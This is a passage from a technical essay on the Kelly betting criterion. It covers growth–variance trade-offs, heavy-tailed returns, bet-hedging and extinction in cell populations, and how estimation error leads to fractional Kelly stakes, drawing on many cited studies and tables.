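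One study fits daily data from 2004 to 2014 with a model that switches between rising and falling markets. The Kelly strategy in this model holds 54% of capital in shares. If wealth starts the day 0.2% above the path, the chance of ending it below is 36%, and if it starts 1.8% above, the chance is 3%. The average shortfall, when there is one, changes much less, from 0.62% in the first case to 0.77% in the second.

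The investor's stake therefore depends on how close wealth is to the path. With a 5% limit on the chance of a shortfall and no penalty, the investor holds the full Kelly amount of shares when wealth is 1.8% above the path, but only 15% of that amount when it is 0.2% above. With a moderate penalty, the investor holds 46% and 3% of the Kelly amount at those two levels. When rounds are independent and identical, a penalty on v instead leads to the same stake at every level of wealth.

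### The same variance with opposite skew

The variance also doesn't depend on whether large deviations from g are above or below it. For example, two bets can each have g = 0.02 and v = 0.01 per round. The "rare loss" bet gains 4.4% in 19 rounds out of 20 on average and loses 34% in the other. The "rare gain" bet loses 0.3% in 19 rounds out of 20 on average and gains 58% in the other. Their log returns are mirror images of each other around g.

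| Event | Predicted from g and v | Rare loss | Rare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind after 1 round | 42% | 5% | 95% |
| Behind after 10 rounds | 26% | 40% | 60% |
| Behind after 25 rounds | 16% | 13% | 28% |
| Behind after 100 rounds | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Down by 30% or more after 10 rounds | 3.9% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Ever falling to half | 6.3% | about 10% | 0.0006% |

After one round, the predicted chance of being behind is far too high for one bet and far too low for the other. By 100 rounds it is within about two percentage points of the actual chance for both, because the central limit theorem makes the sum of the log returns close to normal. The prediction for the chance of ever falling to half does not improve in this way, because most such falls happen early, before the sum is close to normal.

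Which bet looks safer depends on what the gambler fears. The rare-gain gambler is behind more often than not after ten rounds, but only by about 3%. The rare-loss gambler is usually ahead at first but has about a one in ten chance of losing half the money at some point. After five rounds, the rare-loss bet is ahead 77% of the time and the rare-gain bet 23%, so someone who judged them by that record would pick the rare-loss bet.

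Busseti and colleagues' condition distinguishes the two bets. The largest d that satisfies it is about 2.7 for the rare-loss bet and 17.4 for the rare-gain bet, whereas 2g/v is 4 for both. For the rare-loss bet, the condition guarantees that the chance of halving is at most 15%. The true chance is lower than that, but higher than the 6.3% that g and v give.

The distribution of returns can change which stakes lead to ruin. For Thorp's coin, which wins 53% of the time, the Kelly stake is 6% and the growth rate is negative for stakes above about 12%. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) replaces the coin with a variance-gamma model, in which prices follow a clock that speeds up and slows down at random. In that model the growth rate turns negative at a stake of about 8%, and with one setting it turns negative at the Kelly stake.

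### When the variance is infinite

Some log returns have tails so heavy that v is infinite. The ratio g/s is then zero for every stake, as Hakobyan and Lototsky note, so it can't rank stakes. The drawdown formula becomes x⁰ = 1, which predicts that every investor will fall to every level. That is false if g is positive.

Vlasiuk (2025), in *Lévy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals*, models prices whose log returns follow a Lévy-stable distribution over a limited range of horizons. The Lévy-stable family includes the normal distribution, but its other members have much heavier tails. An index α sets how heavy the tails are, with α = 2 for the normal. When 1 < α < 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.

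Fluctuations over a time τ then grow like τ^(1/α) instead of √τ. With α = 1.5, they are 6.3 times as large over 16 days as over one day, whereas the square-root rule gives a factor of four. A bank that measures its daily losses correctly but scales them up by the square root of time will underestimate its losses over longer periods.

The trend in log capital also takes longer to exceed the typical fluctuation. If the typical fluctuation in one round is five times g, the square-root rule puts the crossover at 5² = 25 rounds. With α = 1.5, the two are equal when n = 5n^(2/3), which gives n = 5³ = 125 rounds.

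To compare investments, Vlasiuk replaces the standard deviation with

(E|R − E[R]|^p)^(1/p)

where R is the return and p lies between 1 and α. This quantity is finite, so the ratio of mean return to it exists. Vlasiuk also proposes a version with p = α, but that moment is infinite for these distributions, and the ratio is zero again.

Drawdowns are harder to limit. If large losses in log capital have a tail of this kind, the average of A^(−d) is infinite for every d above zero, so the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of starting capital has no bound of the form x^d. For deep falls, that chance declines only like 1/(ln(1/x))^(α−1). With α = 1.5, an investor with a 10% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of their capital would have roughly a 5% chance of ever falling to a hundred-millionth of it.

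This applies only to someone who is fully invested or has borrowed. An investor who rebalances to a fixed share of cash after every round can't end a round with less than that cash. ln A then has a lower bound, so v can be infinite only because of gains, and the drawdown guarantee holds again.

Vlasiuk instead limits the stake so that a loss with a chosen small probability can't bankrupt the investor. Under this limit, the approximately best stake shrinks as the time τ between adjustments grows, in proportion to τ^(1 − 2/α). With α = 1.5, an investor who adjusts the portfolio every eight days should hold about half as much of the risky asset as one who adjusts it daily. If returns were normal, the time between adjustments wouldn't affect the stake.

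## Biological populations as compounding capital

A population of cells or plants also compounds. Each generation multiplies its size by a factor that depends on conditions, so the logarithm of population size adds up over generations as log capital adds up over races. Lacoste and colleagues match the two item by item:

| Gambling | Biology |
|---|---|
| Result of a race | Environment in one generation |
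| Horse | Type of organism, such as growing or dormant |
| Stake on a horse | Share of the population that is of that type |
| Odds | Average number of descendants of that type |
| Private information | Cue that an organism senses |
| Capital | Population size |
| Bankruptcy | Extinction |
| Gambler | None |

Population growth matches Kelly's horse race exactly if only one type can reproduce in each environment and all the others die. Let uₓ be the share of the population suited to environment x and fₓ the number of descendants each of its members leaves. Environment x multiplies the population by uₓfₓ, which corresponds to bₓ/rₓ in the horse race. The population grows fastest when the shares equal the probabilities of the environments.

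Even then the odds need not be fair, because no bookmaker sets them. Suppose there are two environments and two types, and each type triples in its own environment. The inverse odds sum to only 2/3, and a population split evenly between the types grows by half every generation in either environment. Its growth rate is a constant 0.405.

### Dormant bacteria

Most organisms leave some survivors in the wrong environment, so the special case seldom applies exactly. Bacteria that survive antibiotics by lying dormant are the standard example. Levien, Min and colleagues (2020) recount in *Non-genetic variability* that J. W. Bigger treated bacteria with penicillin in the 1940s and found that about one cell in a million survived. Decades later, Balaban and colleagues followed single lineages of *E. coli* in tiny channels and found that the survivors had become dormant at random before exposure to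 the drug.

In the model that Lacoste and colleagues use, a dormant cell leaves one descendant (itself) in any environment. A growing cell leaves two when there is no antibiotic and none when there is. If a share u of the cells is dormant, the population changes by the factor u in a generation with antibiotics and by u + 2(1 − u) = 2 − u in a generation without. With pₐ as the chance of antibiotics, the mean growth rate is

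g(u) = pₐ ln u + (1 − pₐ) ln(2 − u)

Setting the derivative to zero gives pₐ/u = (1 − pₐ)/(2 − u), and so

u = 2pₐ

The best dormant share is twice the chance of antibiotics if that chance is below one half. Above one half, a population does best to stay entirely dormant and not grow.

This is the same problem as betting on the even-money coin. The growing cells are the stake, the dormant cells are the money held back, and a generation without antibiotics is a win. If antibiotics appear in one generation out of four, half the cells should be dormant, just as a gambler should hold back half their capital when the coin wins three times in four.

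When antibiotics are rarer, a population can reduce its fluctuations by giving up very little growth. With a 1% chance of antibiotics per generation, the fastest-growing population has 2% of its cells dormant, a growth rate of 0.637 and a standard deviation of 0.457. A population with 4% dormant cells grows only 0.5% more slowly and fluctuates 15% less. A population with no dormant cells has the highest expected size, but the first dose wipes it out.

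The formula assumes that each cell draws its type afresh every generation and that successive generations are independent, whereas real antibiotic treatments and dormancy both last for a while. Under these assumptions, one dormant cell in a million would be optimal if antibiotics came once in two million generations.

Levien and colleagues define bet-hedging as accepting a lower arithmetic mean of offspring numbers in exchange for a higher geometric mean. The 2% dormant share fits this definition because it maximises g. Raising the share to 4% lowers both means, and the only benefit is steadier growth. Over 22 years in Arizona, Venable found that desert plants whose success varied more from year to year germinated a smaller fraction of their seeds. This supports the idea that plants hold seeds back to raise their long-run growth, but it does not establish that they hold back more than the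 share that maximises it.

### Two types in an environment that lasts

Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste (2022), in *Pareto-optimal trade-off for phenotypic switching of populations in a stochastic environment*, extended their work on the horse race to a large population in which conditions persist. The environment alternates at random between good and bad spells. Cells of type A grow fast in good spells and die fast in bad ones, while cells of type B change slowly in both. In the main example the growth rates per unit of time are:

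| | Good spell | Bad spell |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2 | −2 |
| Type B | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The environment changes at the rate κ = 1, so a spell lasts one unit of time on average. Cells cannot sense it. They turn from A into B at a constant rate π₁ and from B into A at a constant rate π₂, and these two rates are the strategy. The numbers of cells follow

dN_A/dt = (k_A − π₁)N_A + π₂N_B

dN_B/dt = π₁N_A + (k_B − π₂)N_B

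where k_A and k_B are the growth rates in the current spell.

Each spell multiplies the pair (N_A, N_B) by a matrix, so growth over many spells is a product of random matrices, and the order of multiplication generally affects the result. If cells never changed type, each type would grow separately and the order of the spells would not matter. When cells do change type, the gain from a good spell depends on how many A cells the earlier spells left behind. The gambler divides the whole capital again before every race, whereas a population carries its composition over from one spell to the next. The logarithm of a matrix product is not a sum of separate logarithms, so Kelly's calculation no longer works.

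With two types there is a way round this. Let φ be the share of A cells and Δ = k_A − k_B. Then

dφ/dt = Δφ(1 − φ) − π₁φ + π₂(1 − φ)

The first term represents selection, which raises φ in good periods and lowers it in bad ones. The other two come from cells changing type. The population grows at the instantaneous rate μ = k_B + Δφ, and the change in log population is the integral of μ over time.

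If spells are long, the best strategy resembles proportional betting. Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler showed in 2005 that the optimal switching rates then match the rates at which the environment changes. This follows from counting the gains and losses from one good spell, with average length 1/κ. During the spell, A cells switch to B at rate π₁, which lowers log population by about π₁/κ. When it ends, the population regrows from the surviving B cells, whose share is proportional to π₁, and this contributes ln π₁ plus a constant to log population. The sum ln π₁ − π₁/κ is highest at π₁ = κ.

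When the environment changes faster, matching its switching rates is no longer optimal. *Phenotypic switching of populations of cells in a stochastic environment* (2017) finds that at intermediate speeds the best switching rates are markedly lower than the environment's, about a quarter as high in the main example. When the environment changes faster still, at rates of 1 and 3.3, a population of a single type grows fastest.

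### Growth from following the environment

Both types in the example have an average growth rate of zero over good and bad spells. A population whose share of A cells stayed constant would therefore not grow, yet a population using the best strategy grows at 0.239.

Yang, Kocher and Dill (2025), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments*, explain where such growth comes from. They split the long-term growth rate exactly into two parts. "Generalism" is what a population would gain if its composition were unrelated to the environment. "Tracking" is the extra gain from having more of the right type at the right time. With two equally common environments, tracking equals

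¼ · (φ in good spells − φ in bad spells) · 3.6

for the growth rates above, where φ stands for the average share of A cells in each kind of spell, and 3.6 adds the 1.8 by which A outgrows B in good spells to the 1.8 by which B outlasts A in bad ones. Generalism is zero here, so a growth rate of 0.239 requires the share of A cells to be about 27 percentage points higher in good spells than in bad ones. No cell senses anything. Selection shifts the composition, and random switching keeps both types present so that selection has something to work on.

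Tracking needs an intermediate switching rate. When cells rarely switch, one type takes over and the composition stops responding, and when they switch very rapidly, they change type before selection can act. Tracking also vanishes if the environment is nearly always the same or changes too quickly to follow. In Yang and colleagues' simple model of drug resistance, turning a drug on and off rapidly removes the pathogen's tracking gain, and an intermediate share of time on the drug minimises the rest of its growth. Clinical trials of alternating cancer drugs have had mixed results.

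Their analysis concerns the mean growth rate only. Slow environments, which give the most room for tracking, also produce the largest fluctuations.

### Two variances that are easy to confuse

The variance v that matters for risk is the elapsed time multiplied by the variance of the finite-time growth rate, in the limit of long times. Unterberger derived an exact formula for it in a companion paper. Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste test that formula against simulations and compare v with the variance of the instantaneous rate μ, which an experimenter can measure from a single long record.

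The two differ because μ is correlated over time. A population that is growing now will probably still be growing a moment later, and these correlations add to v, as they do for races that depend on one another. If the environment changes at the same rate κ in both directions, the correlation fades roughly as e^(−2κt). Adding it up over all time gaps gives

v ≈ Var(μ)/κ

The table compares this rule with the published values for four speeds:

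| Rate of environmental change, κ | Switching rate, π₁ = π₂ | Growth rate, g | Var(μ) | Var(μ)/κ | Published v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.81 | 1.24 | 124 | 120.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.638 | 1.4 | 14 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.238 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.037 | 1.24 | 0.124 | 1.28 |

The last entry seems to be ten times too large, since the exact formula reduces to Var(μ)/κ when the environment changes fast. The paper presents the agreement between 1.28 and 1.24 as a sign that the two variances coincide in fast environments. The variances have different units, so they cannot be equal in general. They nearly agree at κ = 1 only because a spell happens to last one unit of time.

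Var(μ) is almost the same in all four cases, but v falls by a factor of about a thousand from the slowest environment to the fastest. Someone who judged risk by momentary fluctuations would miss this difference.

### The front for switching populations

To find the strategies that trade growth against fluctuation as well as possible, Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste maximise g − a·s over the two switching rates, in the main example with κ = 1. They use simulated annealing, a search that starts with arbitrary rates and tries random changes. It accepts every change that improves the score and, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, some that worsen it, so it can escape from a merely local optimum. Four of the resulting strategies are:

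| Strategy | A to B, π₁ | B to A, π₂ | Risk weight, a | Growth rate, g | Standard deviation, s | 2g/v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 0.263 | 0.246 | 0.04 | 0.239 | 1.13 | 0.37 |
| Slightly slower | 0.346 | 0.255 | 0.09 | 0.235 | 1.07 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 0.569 | 0.207 | 0.22 | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Slowest | 6.894 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00007 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

Farther down the front, cells leave type A more readily, and a larger share of the population is the hardy type B. As in the horse race, the front is nearly vertical at its fastest point. The second strategy reduces growth by 1.7% and fluctuation by 5%, and the middle one reduces them by 12% and 19%. The reductions in fluctuation are smaller than in the two-horse race.

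At the lower end, a gambler can always bet at the risk-free stakes and have no fluctuation, but this population always fluctuates, because even type B grows in good spells and shrinks in bad ones. Under the slowest-growing strategy, almost all cells are type B, growth is practically zero, and the standard deviation is 0.20.

### Testing the front against extinction

To check whether v measures a danger to populations, Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste ran 8,000 simulations of each of the four strategies, over 500 units of time. They counted a population as extinct if it fell below a chosen fraction of its starting size. Whatever the fraction, the fastest strategy went extinct more often than the slightly slower one, and the middle strategy went extinct less often than both. The slowest went extinct most often. Along the whole front, with the fraction set at 1/e (about 37%), the risk of extinction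 was lowest at a risk weight of about 0.25.

The drawdown formula explains this pattern. In continuous time the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting size is x^(2g/v), so the risk depends on the last column of the table. The chance of falling to a hundredth is 18% for the fastest strategy, 15% for the slightly slower one and 10% for the middle one. Moving down from the top of the front, v at first falls proportionally faster than g, so the exponent rises and the risk falls. Near the bottom, g approaches zero while v stays above zero, so the exponent also approaches zero. Almost every population with the slowest strategy would eventually fall to a hundredth, and about 30% would do so within the 500 units simulated.

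In the horse race at fair odds, the risk does not rise again, because v goes to zero faster than g as the gambler approaches the risk-free stakes. It rises again in the biological model because no type is safe. A penalty on s alone would push such a population into a part of the front where its growth fluctuates little but it eventually dies out.

Cavallero tested the same formula on a two-horse race, simulating 4,000 sequences of 100 races for each ruin level. The predicted and simulated chances of ruin roughly agreed, both for Kelly's stakes and for stakes in the reverse proportions.

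### Small populations

The simulations above treat population size as continuous, which makes sense for millions of cells but not for ten. Dávila-Romero, Cao-García and Dinis (2024), in *Extinction in agent-based and collective models of bet-hedging*, simulate each cell separately, with random births, deaths and changes of type. A population is extinct when its last cell dies. They run 10,000 simulations of each strategy and compare the results with the formula, in which extinction means a fall to a single cell. For a population that starts with n₀ cells, the formula gives an eventual extinction probability of n₀^(−2g/v).

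| Strategy | Extinct from 10 cells, simulated | From 10 cells, formula | Extinct from 40 cells, simulated | From 40 cells, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest (π₁ = 0.263, π₂ = 0.246) | 36.7% | 42.2% | 18.5% | 25.1% |
| Middle (0.569, 0.207) | 29.6% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Lowest extinction found (0.7, 0.1) | 27.7% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Slowest (6.894, 0.001) | 85.4% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

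(The formula columns are for extinction by time 1,000, which makes a difference only for the slowest strategy.)

The strategies rank in the same order when the model changes, so the case for giving up some growth also holds for small populations. But the gain is smaller than the formula predicts. Starting from 10 cells, the benefit of moving from the fastest strategy to the safest one is 17 percentage points by the formula and 9 in the simulations. The formula overestimates the risk for the fastest strategy and underestimates it for the slowest, whose cells die at random even though the environment hardly affects them.

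Starting size affects extinction risk more than strategy does. Going from 10 cells to 40 halves the extinction risk of the fastest strategy, while switching to the safest strategy cuts it by only a quarter. By interpolation, a population of about 18 cells using the fastest strategy is as safe as a population of 10 using the safest. Most extinctions happen early, and a population that has grown to many thousands has almost no risk of extinction under any of the growing strategies.

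### Competition instead of a risk weight

An investor can set the risk weight a by deciding how much they dislike fluctuation, but it is much less clear what would set it for a population. In *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, Tal and Tran (2020) conclude that any choice of risk aversion or time horizon for evolution would be arbitrary. They replace the trade-off with a contest between two lineages that live through the same sequence of environments. A lineage wins if it is the larger one after n generations and has not fallen below an extinction level along the way.

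If there is no extinction level and starting sizes vary at random, the strategy that maximises g is the only symmetric equilibrium. When one lineage uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too, and this holds for every n. A finite horizon alone therefore does not justify giving up growth for steadiness. The same strategy also wins if the prize goes to the first lineage to reach a set size.

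In Tal and Tran's simulations, the growth-maximising strategy remains the equilibrium when extinction levels are low. When they are high, the equilibrium can move away from that strategy, split into several or disappear. The variance therefore matters in this contest only when extinction is a serious threat, and no single formula describes the outcome in that case.

In one of their examples, a good environment comes with probability 0.75. One type leaves 2.5 descendants in it and 0.1 in the bad one, and the other type leaves 0.2 and 1.4. Growth is fastest when about 79% of the population is of the first type, with g ≈ 0.28 and s ≈ 0.72. Growth doesn't fluctuate when one third of the population is of the first type, but the population then shrinks by 3.3% every generation and is certain to die out.

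### Where the analogy breaks

Information has a different value for a population of cells than for Kelly's gambler, because each cell senses its surroundings separately and the cells' errors can average out. The gambler allocates all of the capital using the same tip, so a wrong tip affects all of it.

Suppose two environments are equally likely, each type doubles in its own environment and dies in the other, and a signal is right three times in four. If all cells receive the same signal, they are like Kelly's gambler with the private wire, and the highest g is 0.131, with s ≈ 0.476. If every cell has its own sensor with independent errors and follows it, three quarters of the cells are right in every generation. The population then grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation, so g is 0.405 and s is zero. Lacoste and colleagues give the general result that the same sensor increases growth more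 when cells sense individually than when the whole population shares one signal. A growth–variance front calculated for a central investor can therefore greatly underestimate the growth of organisms that sense for themselves.

Natural selection also acts on individuals, and a dormant cell gives up its own reproduction for the population's future. Lacoste and colleagues nevertheless report that, in their model, a strategy that maximises long-term growth is stable against mutants, including those that never go dormant. This may not hold with sexual reproduction. If the dormant share is inherited with small mutations, it also evolves towards the optimum, even if cells have no information about the chance of antibiotics. These results concern the point of fastest growth and do not show that selection would move a population further down the front.

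Cells change their own growth conditions by using up nutrients and competing with one another, but the models here assume that the environment changes independently of the population. A gambler affects the odds only when the bets are large enough.

### Experiments

No experiment appears to have measured such a front in a living population. Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste name two observations that might reflect the trade-off, the dormant bacteria and the finding that fission yeast cells die more often when they divide faster, but neither is a comparison of strategies by g and v. Evidence from the wild is even harder to interpret because, as Tal and Tran note, it is difficult to tell whether varied behaviour comes from genetically identical organisms acting at random or from genetic differences between them.

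A direct test would need strains that switch type at different rates, with many separate populations of each strain grown through independently drawn sequences of good and bad conditions. The test needs many populations because v describes how much outcomes differ between histories, and a short record of a single colony gives only Var(μ). Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste suggest bacteria or yeast, since an experimenter can control their environment and watch them for a long time.

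Dávila-Romero and colleagues suggest a way to test whether extinction risk shapes evolution. In many laboratory experiments, researchers let microbes grow, transfer a small sample to fresh medium and repeat. If the sample contains many cells, extinction is rare and the choice of strategy hardly affects it. Diluting the population to very few cells at each transfer would make extinction common enough to give steadier strategies an advantage.

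## Fluctuation risk and the risk of wrong probabilities

A gambler needs the probabilities to calculate the growth rate g and the variance v of any strategy, and outside a casino those probabilities are estimates. Good and bad luck average out over many rounds, but a wrong estimate distorts every round in the same direction. Luck and estimation error are therefore separate reasons to bet less than Kelly, and more data about the probabilities reduces only the estimation error.

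### Luck and error over time

Suppose a gambler keeps a fraction f of capital in an asset with volatility σ and doesn't know its average return μ above the riskless rate. Their knowledge of μ has mean m and variance τ². Over a time T, capital grows above the riskless rate at

fμ − f²σ²/2 + fσ·W/T

where W is the accumulated noise, with mean zero and variance T. The noise is independent of the gambler's ignorance about μ, so the variances add:

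variance of the growth rate over T = f²σ²/T + f²τ²

The luck term f²σ²/T, which equals v/T, shrinks with time, while the error term f²τ² stays the same however long the gambler plays. The variance of log capital due to luck grows in proportion to T, and the variance due to error grows in proportion to T².

If the estimate is the average of N years of past returns, τ² is σ²/N, and the variance becomes f²σ²(1/T + 1/N). In Peters's stock-market example volatility is 18%. With 50 years of records and all capital in shares, the standard deviations of the annual growth rate are:

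| Years invested, T | From luck | From error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 2.5% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

Luck adds more uncertainty to the investor's growth rate than error in the estimate of μ does, until the investor has held shares for as long as the records go back. After that, the estimation error adds more. The investor can't measure this error from the swings in their own capital, because μ stays the same throughout their history.

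A gambler who simply maximises expected log capital can ignore τ. The expected growth rate is fm − f²σ²/2, so the best stake is m/σ², as if m were the true return. In *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, Browne and Whitt (1996) derive a similar result for repeated bets with unknown odds, where the best stake is a linear function of the posterior mean, the average estimate after taking account of all results so far. This gambler should bet less if m is too high, but not because of uncertainty alone.

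A gambler who penalises variance has a further reason, and it gets stronger with the horizon. If the penalty is γ times the variance of log capital per year, and the stake stays fixed, the best fraction of the Kelly stake m/σ² is

c = 1/(1 + 2γ(1 + T/N))

With γ = ½ and 50 years of records, this is about a half for a short investment, a third for a 50-year investment and a sixth for a 200-year one. Without estimation error, it would be a half at every horizon.

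### Why overestimates cost more

Staking a fraction c of the Kelly stake gives c(2 − c) of the maximum growth, so half the Kelly stake gives three quarters of it and twice the Kelly stake gives none. In Peters's market, shares earn 5% above the riskless rate. An investor who thinks they earn 10% above it borrows to hold 3.1 times their capital in shares. Their capital grows no faster than cash, with a standard deviation of 56% a year. An investor who thinks shares earn only 2.5% above the riskless rate stakes half the Kelly amount and beats cash by 2.9% a year, with a quarter of the standard deviation.

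In the horse race, betting on wrong beliefs b reduces growth by exactly D(p|b) per race. For an even-money coin that wins 75% of the time, the loss is 0.050 per toss for a gambler who believes the chance is 60% and 0.092 for one who believes it is 90%. Both beliefs are off by 15 percentage points, but growth has 29 times the variance for the gambler who believes 90%.

This loss doesn't depend on the odds, but the most the gambler can gain, D(p|r), does. A small edge therefore leaves little room for error. If a coin pays even money and wins 55% of the time, a gambler who bets the Kelly stake of 10% has a growth rate of 0.005 per toss. A gambler who believes the chance is 60% stakes 20%, and their growth rate is slightly below zero. In a test of 100 tosses, this coin has about an 18% chance of winning 60 or more.

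### How estimation error leads to fractional Kelly

The average cost of estimation follows from the rule that the growth lost is half the squared distance between the investor's exposure and Kelly's. Let θ = μ/σ. An investor who holds the Kelly portfolio for the average of N years of returns misses the right exposure by a random amount with variance 1/N, so their average growth above the riskless rate is

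½(θ² − 1/N)

In Peters's market θ is about 0.28, and this is negative if the records cover fewer than 13 years. Scaling the estimated stake by c gives average growth of cθ² − ½c²(θ² + 1/N), which is highest at

c = θ²/(θ² + 1/N)

The best fraction is a half with 13 years of records and 79% with 50.

Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, derive this fraction using a shrinkage estimator, which mixes a noisy but unbiased estimate with a steady target. If the estimate is the average past return and the target is the riskless rate, full Kelly on the mixture is identical to fractional Kelly on the raw average. Choosing a Kelly fraction then amounts to choosing how far to shrink, which can be estimated from the data.

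Their simulation used large US stocks that traded from 1999 to 2010. In each of 1,000 trials, they picked 25 stocks at random and built two portfolios, one using shrunken average returns with estimated variances and covariances, and the other using raw averages with the true variances and covariances. The portfolio with shrunken averages lost far less growth, so errors in the average return matter most.

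Rising and Wyner conclude that fractional Kelly succeeds in practice because it reduces estimation error, not because it reduces risk. The simulation supports the claim about growth, but it doesn't measure what lower fluctuation is worth to an investor. Since a penalty on variance also leads to fractional Kelly, the fraction an investor chooses doesn't reveal the reason for it. The two reasons can be distinguished as data accumulate, because the shrinkage fraction rises towards one while the fraction from the variance penalty stays the same.

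An investor may have both reasons, and then the two fractions multiply. *The Axiomatic Trader* makes this point for any objective that subtracts a multiple of the mean square return. It also limits the fraction by the number of parameters that a researcher has fitted. With d parameters, N independent observations and a highest attainable Sharpe ratio of ρ per period, the best fraction is at most

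1/(1 + d/(ρ²N))

With five parameters, 2,500 days of data and a ceiling of 0.05 a day, the limit is 56% of Kelly. The limit applies to the raw estimate, so a researcher who shrinks the estimate and also cuts the stake for estimation error corrects for that error twice.

Errors in the estimated variances also push stakes up. *Shrinkage estimation of Kelly portfolios* (Han, Yu and Mathew, 2019) shows that the usual estimate of the Kelly portfolio, which puts sample averages into the formula, is biased. Hakobyan and Lototsky report that the estimated holdings are too large when log returns are normally distributed. The formula divides by an estimated variance, and dividing by a noisy number gives too large a result on average. In the simplest model, with normal returns on d assets and N observations, the holdings are too large by a factor of (N − 1)/(N − d − 2). For 25 assets and 60 months of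 data, this factor is 1.8, so removing the bias alone means cutting the estimated portfolio to 56% of its size.

Han and colleagues propose an unbiased estimate and a shrinkage estimate that minimises the expected loss of growth. In their simulations the shrinkage estimate loses the least growth and the usual estimate the most. Both new estimates also did better than the usual one in tests on US stocks.

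Kan and Zhou prove in *Optimal portfolio choice with parameter uncertainty* that an investor who estimates the parameters of several assets should never hold only riskless assets and the mix of risky assets that looks best in the sample, because adding another risky portfolio can reduce the damage from estimation error. Fractional Kelly shrinks the whole portfolio without changing the estimated mix, so it is not the best response to estimation error when there are several assets.

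### Hedging the error with options

Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, try to remove the error instead of betting less. In their model, a stock's price is multiplied by u or 1/u each round, and a bond pays a fixed rate. In one example, u is 1.5, both moves are equally likely and the bond pays 5%. The Kelly investor puts 20% of capital in the stock and earns a growth rate of 0.052 per round. An investor who wrongly thinks u is 3 puts in 46% and earns 0.047, less than the bond's 0.049.

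The investor may also trade a put option, the right to sell the stock at a set price. If u is right, the option adds nothing, because the best portfolio with it pays the same in each outcome as the best portfolio without it. If u is wrong, the two portfolios' payoffs differ. Buying options helps when the stock moves more than the investor assumed, and selling them helps when it moves less.

Since the investor doesn't know which error they have made, they split their capital between a portfolio that buys options and one that sells them. Lillo and colleagues prove that the combined growth rate approaches that of the better portfolio. This is because, with half the starting capital in each, total capital is always at least half of what the better portfolio alone would have produced. Splitting therefore lowers log capital by at most ln 2, which is 0.14 per round over 5 rounds and 0.002 per round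 over 300. In their simulations, the combination isn't always the best choice after 5 rounds, but it matches the better portfolio after 300.

Lillo and colleagues conclude that this fully eliminates estimation risk, but that holds only under the strong assumption that the option's price is calculated from the investor's own wrong value of u. The portfolios profit because the option seller has made the same mistake, and this profit would disappear if the price reflected the true size of the moves. The theorem also concerns only g. Over a long run, the combination has the variance v of whichever portfolio grows fastest.

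### Learning during play

A gambler who keeps betting also keeps collecting data. Despons and colleagues let a gambler start a race series with no knowledge of the probabilities and update the stakes by Laplace's rule of succession. After t races, the stake on horse x is

(number of wins by x + 1)/(t + M)

where M is the number of horses. The gambler begins with equal stakes and never stakes nothing on a horse, so no surprise winner can bankrupt them. After t races, the expected growth lost in the next race is about

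D(p|b) ≈ (M − 1)/(2t)

These losses add up to about ½(M − 1) ln t in log capital. The total grows without limit, but the average loss per race goes to zero, so the gambler's long-run growth rate equals Kelly's. On the coin that wins three times in four, a learner typically has about a sixth of the Kelly gambler's capital after 100 tosses and an eighteenth after 1,000. The average loss in log capital per toss falls from 0.017 to 0.003.

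At first the learner may lose money outright. On average log capital stops falling after about

t* = (M − 1)/(2D(p|r))

races, and Despons and colleagues advise a gambler who can wait that long before betting to do so. For the 55% coin, t* is 100 tosses, which is also the lower bound 1/σ_q² on the time that growth needs to outweigh its fluctuations for any fixed bet. With small edges the two times always agree for two horses, because the same random results obscure the edge in the gambler's capital and in the data. With ten horses, the learning time is nine times the lower bound. If each race also depends on the previous winner, the gambler has ten sets of probabilities to learn, and learning takes ten times longer for the same Kelly growth rate.

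Despons and colleagues calculate only one fluctuation, the uncertainty of the estimated probabilities, which shrinks like 1/√t. The variance of growth is easy to add. With two horses, the variance of the gap between the learner's log capital and the Kelly gambler's settles at about ½, while the variance of log capital itself grows by v in every race. In the long run the learner therefore has the same growth rate and the same variance per race as the Kelly gambler. Learning removes the error in the probabilities but not the randomness of the races, so a gambler who wants less fluctuation still has to reduce the learned stakes.

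Despons and colleagues let a new gambler start from the bookmaker's odds, as if the results of some imaginary past races had matched them. This reduces early losses if the odds are closer to the true probabilities than equal stakes are, but it doesn't change the long-run loss from having to learn the probabilities. The method also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. Laplace's rule gives every past race the same weight, so a gambler with a long record responds slowly if the horses' chances change.

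Learning also does not protect against a bad starting assumption. *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Optimization with Discrepancy-based Posterior Ambiguity* (2026) warns that a wrong prior can make an investor overconfident in the updated estimate. In the paper, the investor evaluates each portfolio under a set of estimates around the updated one. The worst estimate in the set can change over time, so a plan chosen today may look wrong tomorrow, as it may under a variance penalty.

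### Choosing a point on an estimated front

All of this affects a gambler who wants to pick a point on the Pareto front. Take again the race in which the outsider wins with probability 0.2 and has inverse odds of 0.4. After 64 past races, the standard error of the estimated chance is 0.05, so beliefs of 0.15 and 0.25 are both quite ordinary. They lead to these results:

| Believed chance | Strategy | Stake on outsider | Calculated g | Actual g | Calculated s | Actual s |
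|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Kelly | 0.15 | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.475 | 0.532 |
| 0.15 | Half Kelly | 0.275 | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0.201 | 0.226 |
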